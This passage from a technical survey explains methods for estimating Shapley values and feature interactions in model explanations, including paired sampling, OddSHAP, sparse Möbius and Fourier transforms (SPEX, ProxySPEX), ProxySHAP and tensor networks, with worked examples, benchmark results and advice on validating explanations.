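The three-player game shows how the noise cancels. An additive fit must give the three players values that add up to 12, so the worth of each one- or two-player coalition estimates one player's value. A alone is worth 4, which suggests a value of 4 for A. BC is worth 5, which suggests a value of 12 − 5 = 7 for A.

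| Player | Estimate from the player alone | Estimate from the other two players | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.67 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5.17 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.17 |

The estimate from A alone leaves out every interaction, while the estimate from the other two players gives A the full value of every interaction it takes part in. Their average gives A half of each pair effect, which is its share in the Shapley value. It also gives A half of the triple effect instead of a third, which leaves an error of one sixth of −1, or about −0.17.

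Suppose now that we can afford only four of the six intermediate coalitions. If we choose A, B and their complements BC and AC, the additive fit gives 5.5, 5 and 1.5. An order-two fit has one more coefficient than there are conditions, so we can choose the worth c that it assigns to C alone. Whatever we choose, the polynomial is

4x_A + 2x_B + c·x_C + (3 + c)x_A x_B − c·x_A x_C + (3 − c)x_B x_C

Splitting each pair coefficient equally between its two players gives A a value of 4 + (3 + c)/2 − c/2 = 5.5, and B and C again get 5 and 1.5. The unknown c cancels, so the order-two fit gives the same Shapley values as the additive one. The additive fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.24 per player over the three ways to choose two complementary pairs, and 1.24 over the 12 other ways to choose four coalitions.

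Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that this equality holds for every game, as long as the sample determines the order-two fit. An additive fit to paired samples therefore accounts for all the pair terms without estimating them, and needs only about n + 1 coalitions instead of n(n + 1)/2. Their experiments also suggested that order three and order four give the same estimates under paired sampling, but they could not prove it.

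Fumagalli and colleagues gave the proof for every odd order k and the order k + 1 in the paper that introduced OddSHAP. They use the Fourier basis, in which the parity function of a group is odd if the group has an odd number of members and even otherwise. In a paired sample, the squared error of a fit splits into one part that involves only the odd functions and another that involves only the even ones. Going from order one to order two, or from three to four, adds only even functions, so it leaves the odd part of the fit unchanged.

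For pairs, by contrast, the Shapley interaction index gives a coalition and its complement equal weights, so a pair's score depends only on the sums of their worths. For AB, these sums are 12 for ABC and the empty coalition, 10 for AB and C, 6 for AC and B, and 9 for BC and A, and the score is ½(12 + 10 − 6 − 9) = 3.5. Single-player and pair scores therefore use different halves of the information in a paired sample, so accurate Shapley value estimates do not imply accurate pair scores.

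### OddSHAP and its benchmark

Under paired sampling, interaction terms improve the Shapley value estimates only when they include order three or higher. This is a problem in larger games because the number of triples grows quickly, reaching 166,650 with 101 players. In the PolySHAP tests, the full order-three fit was the most accurate method on five of the smaller tabular games. With 60 or more players, the budget allowed only a small share of the triples, and the gains were modest.

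OddSHAP therefore selects a few odd-order groups instead of including all of them. It works in three steps.

1. Draw m coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the worths, calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the odd-order groups with the largest ones.
3. Fit the odd part of the game with the parity functions of the single players and the selected groups, using the Shapley weights and holding the total exact.

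The Shapley values follow from the fitted Fourier coefficients as φ_i = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the odd-order groups T that contain i. In the running example, A's Shapley value is −2(−2.875 + 0.125/3) = 5.67. OddSHAP keeps one regression column for every ten coalitions in its budget. With 101 players and a budget of 11,126, it can include about 1,000 groups besides the single players. If the budget is below ten coalitions per player, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

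The trees only determine the choice of columns, so a poor choice makes the estimate noisier but does not change the value it converges to. Computing the Shapley values directly from the trees would leave an error wherever the trees misrepresent the game.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other methods on eight games with 14 to 101 players, at budgets of roughly 100 coalitions per player. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5. For seven methods, the table shows the mean squared error on four of the games, as a multiple of OddSHAP's, and the average rank over the games each method could handle.

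| Method | Film reviews, 14 words | Image, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ for single players | 16 | 9 | 5,200 | 280 | 7.75 |
| SVARM (stratified averaging) | 8 | 4 | 830 | 115 | 6.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 13 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 5.62 |
| Additive regression, paired | 1.7 | 2.7 | 8 | 6 | 3.25 |
| Trees with an averaged correction | 0.7 | 0.8 | 71 | 4 | 2.62 |
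| Fractional factorial design | 35 | 41 | 0.15 | not run | 5.75 |
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

Both regression methods are much more accurate than pure averaging, especially in the larger games. At a fixed budget of 10,000, adding about 1,000 interactions to the additive regression reduced its error at least sixfold, and 62-fold on the cancer data. Adding many more increased the error again, because the regression then had too few coalitions per column.

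OddSHAP had a slightly higher error than trees with an averaged correction on the two neural networks, for film reviews and images. The other six games are based on boosted-tree models, and OddSHAP uses boosted trees to select its interactions, so the benchmark favours it. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco had made the same point about tree-based estimators in their own tests.

The fractional factorial design, a method by Zhou and colleagues, evaluates a fixed set of coalitions that would give exact Shapley values if all interactions of order five and above were zero. It was the most accurate method on the cancer data but much worse than OddSHAP on both neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among five or more players are negligible in the tree models but still contribute in the networks. That contribution need not be large. On the film reviews, the design's mean squared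 error of 0.0016 corresponds to an error of about 0.04 per word, on a score that ranges from −1 to 1. Kang and colleagues' order-four fits reproduced almost all of the variance for reviews of similar length. Both results are compatible with a small contribution from high-order interactions, which matters only when we need Shapley values with errors below about 0.04 per word.

Pairing also gives the regression half as many rows as independent draws would, because two evaluations provide only one equation for the odd part of the game. Paired sampling is therefore not guaranteed to do better, although it did on every game in the benchmark. If the number of columns keeps rising with the budget, computing time grows with the cube of the budget, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions at large budgets.

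## Finding a few interactions among hundreds of players

With 14 or 30 players, a regression can have a column for every pair and perhaps every triple. A long prompt or a set of training images has far too many groups of players for that.

| Order | Groups among 100 players | Groups among 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 41,417,124,750 |
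| 5 | 75,287,520 | about 8 × 10^12 |

With 100 players, there are about 79 million groups of up to five. A regression with one column for each group needs at least that many coalitions, and evaluating them takes about nine days at ten milliseconds per model run. Solving the regression takes about 5 × 10^23 operations, or some 16,000 years at a trillion operations per second. The LASSO still has to compare every column with the data.

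Limiting the order to five has already cut the list from 2^100 groups to 79 million. Sparsity shortens the search further. If only 200 of those groups matter, identifying them takes at most 5,400 yes-or-no answers, or 27 per group. A few thousand well-chosen model runs could in principle supply those answers. Hierarchy also shortens the search. If 20 of the 100 players matter and every important pair includes at least one of them, only 1,790 pairs are candidates. If 30 of those pairs matter and every important triple extends one of them, at most 2,940 triples are candidates.

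### The sparse Möbius transform

In their paper on the Möbius transform, Kang and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses sparsity and borrows ideas from group testing. Group testing goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman observed that pooling soldiers' blood samples reduces the number of syphilis tests. Similarly, one model run can test many groups of players at once.

Suppose a game has six players, A to F, and only four nonzero Möbius coefficients: 2 for E, 5 for AC, 4 for AD and −3 for BDF. The algorithm has to find these four among 64.

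We first vary only A and B and keep the other four players present. This takes four runs, with worths of 2 for CDEF, 11 for ACDEF, −1 for BCDEF and 8 for the full coalition. Treated as a game between A and B, these worths give Möbius coefficients of 2 for the empty group, 9 for A, −3 for B and 0 for AB. Because the other players are always present, each of these is a sum of many coefficients from the original game. The 9, for example, is the sum of the coefficients of all groups that contain A but not B.

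To find out which groups are in each sum, we repeat the four runs with one more player absent throughout, which deletes the coefficients of all groups that contain that player.

| Groups in the sum | No one removed | A removed | B removed | C removed | D removed | E removed | F removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A but not B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
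| B but not A | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a sum contains only one coefficient, removing a player either leaves the sum unchanged or makes it zero, and the players whose removal makes it zero are the members of the group. The group is therefore E in the first row, with a coefficient of 2, and BDF in the third, with a coefficient of −3. In the second row, removing C leaves 4 and removing D leaves 5, so at least two groups have collided.

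We then repeat the procedure with C and D as the varying players. The sums are now 2, 5, 1 and 0. The 5 drops to zero when we remove A or C and is otherwise unchanged, so it belongs to AC. The 1 is a collision between AD and BDF.

Now that we know AC, we can subtract AC's contribution from each entry of the collision in the first table. The row becomes 4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, which identifies AD with a coefficient of 4. This step, called peeling, can make other collisions solvable. Peeling stops early only if every remaining sum contains at least two unknown coefficients.

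The example uses 29 different coalitions out of 64. With more players, the saving becomes enormous.

### What the guarantees assume

For a game with K nonzero coefficients, Kang and colleagues use three such designs, each with a number of sums proportional to K. They repeat the designs with each player removed in turn, which takes a number of runs proportional to Kn, and the computing time grows as Kn². They prove that the algorithm recovers every coefficient exactly, except with a probability that shrinks like 1/K. The proof assumes that the K groups with nonzero coefficients are chosen at random from all 2^n groups, that K grows no faster than 2^(n/3), and that n is large.

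A random subset of 100 players has about 50 members, so this theorem covers sparse games of very high order, whereas low-order interactions dominate the games that researchers have measured. The simple design works badly when the interacting groups are small. If we vary ten of 1,000 players, about 97% of all triples contain none of the ten, so their interactions are all added into the same sum.

A second version is for small groups. Each switch in the design removes a set of players chosen to affect about half of the groups of interest. The identification step also removes sets of players, so three tests are enough, for example, to find a single important player among six, because each player can have a different pattern of removals. If the groups are chosen at random from those with at most t members, the number of runs is proportional to K·t·log n. With 1,000 players and groups of up to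 five, t·log₂ n is about 50, compared with n = 1,000 in the first version. The proof requires t to grow no faster than about n^0.41 and K no faster than a power of n.

In simulations with 1,000 players and 100 nonzero coefficients, recovering the coefficients perfectly required evaluating on the order of 100,000 coalitions. On small tabular and language models, the sparse Möbius form was up to twice as faithful as the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values.

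Noise is the method's main weakness. The second theorem allows for noise but assumes that it is the same size in every sum. If the worths themselves are noisy, a design with ten switches combines up to 1,024 of them in one sum, which multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by up to 32. Many small nonzero coefficients have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues call the setting "idealized" in their abstract, and, as mentioned earlier, the method failed in practice on large models.

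### SPEX and error-correcting codes

SPEX also uses collisions and peeling, but in the Fourier basis. In each design, a switch flips a random half of the players, from absent to present or back. Eight switches produce 256 coalitions, whose Fourier transform gives 256 sums of Fourier coefficients. Which sum includes a group's coefficient depends on whether each switch flips an odd or even number of the group's members. For random sets, odd and even are equally likely whatever the group's size, so small groups spread across the sums as evenly as large ones. Two given groups share a sum with probability 1/256. Each sum is also an average over 256 runs, which reduces independent noise instead of amplifying it.

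To identify the groups, SPEX repeats each design several times, each time flipping a different set of players in every coalition. Flipping a set reverses the sign of F(S) if the set contains an odd number of members of S and otherwise leaves F(S) unchanged. A lone coefficient therefore keeps its size, and its signs across the repetitions show which players are in S.

With seven players, three sets are enough to identify a single player. We number the players in binary, from 001 to 111, and let each set contain the players with a 1 in a given position. Player 5 (101) then changes sign in the first and third repetitions. But the pair of players 1 (001) and 4 (100) gives the same pattern, so identifying groups of players takes more sets. Kang and colleagues take these sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. About t·log₂ n sets are enough to identify groups of up to t players among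 n players, and they chose t = 5.

The decoder treats the members of the group as errors in a transmitted message and can correct up to five errors, including any signs misread because of smaller coefficients in the same sum. A pair therefore leaves room for three misread signs, and a group of five leaves room for none. To recover some of the harder cases, SPEX tries reversing the least certain signs. It then checks that the decoded group belongs in that sum, subtracts its coefficient from the other designs and repeats the decoding.

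The number of model runs is about 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂ n, or about 38,000 for 1,000 players. Doubling the number of players adds only 3,840 runs. The coalitions are all known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel.

Kang and colleagues checked whether the groups also made sense to people. In HotpotQA, annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. One input had 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible triples. Its strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences. On inputs short enough for comparison, the ten strongest SPEX interactions matched the annotations better than those of third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf at every budget. In another case, a model that answers questions about images described a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball,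 while different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other.

SPEX fails when the game is not sparse. With 1,000 coefficients of similar size, each of the 256 sums holds about four on average, and few hold just one, which the peeling needs to start. SPEX also fails when the budget is too small. Butler and colleagues gave each method 8n·log₂ n runs, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences, which is enough for only about 32 sums per design. With that budget, SPEX did better than an additive LASSO only on the film reviews in their test of which players most influence the output. When n is small enough to list the low-order groups, Kang and colleagues recommend fitting their parity functions directly with the LASSO, and reserve SPEX for larger games.

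### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX replaces the designed coalitions with random ones and the decoder with decision trees. It has four steps.

1. Draw random coalitions, with each player present with probability 1/2, and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the worths, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the fit on data left out of it, chooses the depth, number and learning rate of the trees.
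3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Fit these coefficients again to the original worths by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step starts at the leaves. A leaf with value c has a single coefficient, F(∅) = c. At a split on player i, let F₀ and F₁ be the coefficients of the branches for i absent and i present. For every group S without i, the combined coefficients are

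F(S) = [F₀(S) + F₁(S)] / 2

F(S ∪ {i}) = [F₀(S) − F₁(S)] / 2

Suppose a tree returns 2 if A is absent. If A is present, it returns 4 without B and 10 with B. The branch with A present has F(∅) = 7 and F(B) = −3. Combining the two branches gives F(∅) = 4.5, F(A) = −2.5, F(B) = −1.5 and F(AB) = 1.5. When both players are present, the coefficients of A and B change sign and that of AB does not, so the prediction is 4.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 10.

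Trees rely on hierarchy because they grow greedily, one split at a time. At the root, the algorithm picks the player whose presence makes the largest difference on its own, then looks for players whose effects depend on it. This suits staircase functions, where high-order effects build on lower-order ones. A tree can miss a group whose members have an effect only when all of them are considered together.

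Butler and colleagues tested this on two artificial games. In one, every subset of an important group also had a nonzero coefficient, and boosted trees did far better than an additive LASSO, random forests and neural networks. The other consisted of ten parity functions, each of five randomly chosen players. No single split on such a function changes the average worth, so the trees had no useful first split and fitted poorly. SPEX is designed for games like this, with a few isolated groups of up to five players.

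Hierarchy seems to be common enough in real models for the approach to be useful. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times as fast for the small review classifier and five times as fast for the larger image model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across the four tasks, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO.

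### Attention heads and training images

The same algorithm can choose which parts of a network to remove. In the study of 96 attention heads described earlier, Butler and colleagues used the fitted game to find the set of heads that should give the highest accuracy for a given number of heads kept. Rewriting the Fourier terms as products of presence variables turns this into a linear problem with yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve. They tested the chosen sets on 111 questions not used in the fitting.

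The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the LASSO, and higher than the best of 5,000 random sets, for all three groups of layers and all three numbers of retained heads. An accuracy measured on 111 questions has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, so the consistent result over nine comparisons is more convincing than any single gap. Collecting the 5,000 scores for the fit took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

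The second study is much larger. Its players are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The worth of a coalition is the margin by which a model trained on it classifies one test image correctly. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had already trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the images. A regression with a term for every pair of images would have 1.25 billion terms, far too many to fit with 300,000 models.

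Butler and colleagues examined 60 test images, six from each class. They looked for synergy, where several training images together help more than the sum of their separate effects, and for redundancy. The redundant groups were usually near-copies. Synergistic groups often contained complementary examples, some from different classes. Butler and colleagues use a heuristic definition, and they note that one supposedly synergistic set consists of redundant bird pictures.

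I would treat the scores themselves with caution for another reason.

The study converts the fitted Fourier terms into Möbius coefficients, which describe how two images interact when the other 49,998 are absent. Every model in the data was trained on 25,000 images, so these coefficients extrapolate far beyond what the trees were fitted to. Banzhaf interaction scores, which describe how a pair interacts when about half of the other images are present, would match the data better.

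### ProxySHAP reads interactions off the leaves

The Fourier step takes a lot of computation for deep trees, because a tree of depth d can have on the order of 4^d coefficients, or about a million at depth ten. The version of ProxySPEX in the *shapiq* package therefore keeps only the largest coefficients, which make up 95% of the total sum of squares. Dropping the rest has little effect on predicted worths but can noticeably distort individual interaction scores.

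ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids Fourier coefficients altogether. As described earlier, the term of a leaf with value c is c times the product of x_i over the set R of players who must be present and of (1 − x_i) over the set L of players who must be absent. Multiplying this out gives one Möbius coefficient of size c for each subset of L, with alternating signs. An interaction index is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, and its weights depend only on group sizes, so subsets of the same size can be counted together. The leaf contributes to the score of a group S only if S lies inside L ∪ R, and the contribution is

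c · Σ_{i=0}^{ℓ−u} (−1)^{i+u} · C(ℓ−u, i) · q(r + u + i)

Here ℓ and r are the sizes of L and R, and u is the number of members of S that are in L. For a group of s players, q(t) is 1/(t − s + 1) for the Shapley interaction index and 1/2^(t−s) for the Banzhaf index.

The earlier leaf with value 5 requires A and B to be present and C to be absent. For the pair AB, u is 0 and the Shapley contribution is 5 · (1 − 1/2) = 2.5. For AC, u is 1 and the contribution is −5 · 1/2 = −2.5. The leaf's Möbius coefficients, 5 for AB and −5 for ABC, give the same two values.

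A leaf that requires 20 players to be absent has over a million Möbius coefficients, but the formula has at most 21 terms. Summing the formula over all leaves gives the trees' exact scores. In tests on nine datasets, this was from two to more than 10,000 times as fast as computing the scores via the Fourier coefficients, except for some third-order scores from very shallow trees.

### Correcting the trees

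The scores are exact for the trees, but the trees may differ from the model. Since interaction indices are linear, the model's score is the trees' score plus the score of the residual game, which is the model's game minus the trees' game. ProxySHAP can estimate the residual game's score by averaging over the sampled coalitions, as SHAP-IQ does. If every coalition is evaluated, the corrected score is exact even if the trees fit the model poorly.

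The variance of this average grows like n^(k−1)/m for groups of k players and a budget of m, so with fewer coalitions its noise can outweigh the error it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the budget is far above n^(k−1). "Far above" seems to mean at least 100 times higher, since n^(k−1) is about 30 to 100 for pairs in medium-sized games, and there the correction helped only at budgets above 10,000. With enough runs, it improved pair scores in games with up to 90 players. For triples, it made scores worse in games with more than 30 players, even at large budgets.

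The method uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to estimate the correction. This breaks an assumption of the variance bound, because the residual game then depends on the sample. However, splitting the coalitions into two sets gave worse results.

### Results on 54 datasets and CLIP

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and molecules, with 12 to 1,776 players. They usually explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured the squared error of the estimated interaction scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. An error of 1 is no better than estimating every score as zero.

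ProxySHAP had the lowest error at most budgets, often by orders of magnitude. Previously, ProxySPEX had been the most accurate at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. KernelSHAP-IQ still did better for pairs in some games with about 30 players and a large budget, which gives its regression enough data for all its columns. A simple linear proxy with a column for every interaction also did best in some cases, and is worth trying when the number of columns is small.

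Tree settings also matter. With more than 1,000 players, 2,000 trees of depth three did much better than the default of 100 trees of depth six. In the comparison with ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX used the same default trees, without the search over settings that is part of its original design. The comparison therefore mainly tests how the two methods extract scores from a given set of trees.

In every tabular game with more than 25 players, the model being explained is a boosted-tree model, and this favours ProxySHAP. The benchmark also includes artificial games and games built on transformers and graph networks. ProxySHAP did well on these, but none has more than 90 players. The results for hundreds or thousands of players are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for long prompts.

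The most realistic large test uses CLIP, with 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens as players. An order-two fit then has up to 2,629 coefficients, more than the number of model runs in the smallest budgets. On 200 image-caption pairs, Thies and colleagues ranked the players by their scores and measured how quickly the match between image and caption changed as they added or deleted players in that order. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than both the regression and ProxySPEX for the same time or number of runs. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't help.

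CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so every masked image can be combined with every masked caption without running the encoders again. In this way, 1,000 calls to each of two versions of CLIP produced about 26,000 worths for one and about 279,000 for the other.

### Low rank instead of sparsity

Tensor networks rely on a different assumption. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, approximate a model near a given input by a function whose 2^n coefficients factor into a network of small tables, such as a chain with one table per player. The approximation is accurate when a few numbers can summarise how any one part of the chain affects the rest. The rank, which is the largest count of numbers needed at any link, determines how much computation the method takes.

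A game can have low rank without being sparse or low order. The parity function and the AND of 1,000 players are each a product of 1,000 factors, so both have rank one. The OR has rank two. Conversely, a game with random effects between every pair of 100 players is only of order two, but its rank is about 50 when the chain is split in the middle. The order of the players in the chain also matters, because a strong interaction between distant players has to be carried through every link between them.

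Once we have the network, we can compute a pair's effect with every other player switched on by the same fraction t. This effect is a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the pair's discrete derivatives summed over coalitions of each size. With 30 players, 29 values of t determine the polynomial, and each value takes four evaluations of the network. A Shapley interaction score therefore takes 116 evaluations instead of the worths of about a billion coalitions. Heidari and colleagues report that their method, TN-SHAP, was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy on standard tabular datasets.

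The scores are exact only for the network. If the network's error is at most ε on every coalition, a Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and a pair score by at most 4ε. If the model does not have low rank, ε stays large unless we increase the network's rank, which takes more computation. Testing random coalitions cannot establish a worst-case bound, because a few untested coalitions may have much larger errors.

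### Checking an explanation on new coalitions

All these methods can return a short, plausible list of groups even when the game breaks their assumptions. The basic safeguard is to run the model on new random coalitions that weren't used for fitting or choosing settings, and compute R² on them. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 new coalitions per input and Kang and colleagues 10,000. With 1,000 coalitions and an R² of 0.8, the standard error of R² is roughly 0.01 if the errors are close to normally distributed. If the interactions barely improve on an additive fit to the same training data, they are either weak or of a kind the method can't find.

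How R² changes with the budget helps to tell these apart. If it is still rising, the method needs more runs. If it has levelled off well below 1, switching methods may help more, for example from trees to SPEX if we suspect isolated groups. For ProxySHAP, the R² of the trees tests only the first part of the estimate. With a large budget, a big difference between the corrected and uncorrected scores also suggests that the trees have missed something.

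A high R² does not guarantee that each listed interaction is real. Because parity functions are orthogonal, the squared errors of all Fourier coefficients add up to the mean squared error of the predictions. With an R² of 0.9, they add up to 10% of the variance of v, so a single coefficient could be off by as much as 0.32 standard deviations of v. The error is usually spread over many coefficients, but R² doesn't identify which ones. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair is four times its Fourier coefficient, so its error is also four times as large.

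We can test a particular group directly, without assuming sparsity or hierarchy. For a pair, each random coalition of the other players gives one discrete derivative from four model runs. Averaging over 100 such coalitions takes 400 runs and estimates the pair's Banzhaf interaction, or its Shapley interaction if we make all coalition sizes equally likely. A triple takes eight runs per coalition, or 800 in total. A group chosen for its high score should be tested on new coalitions, since its score is high partly because of noise.

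Some of the test coalitions should also be missing only a few players. Coalitions with half the players masked rarely contain every member of a large group, so they can't reveal that an explanation has left that group out.
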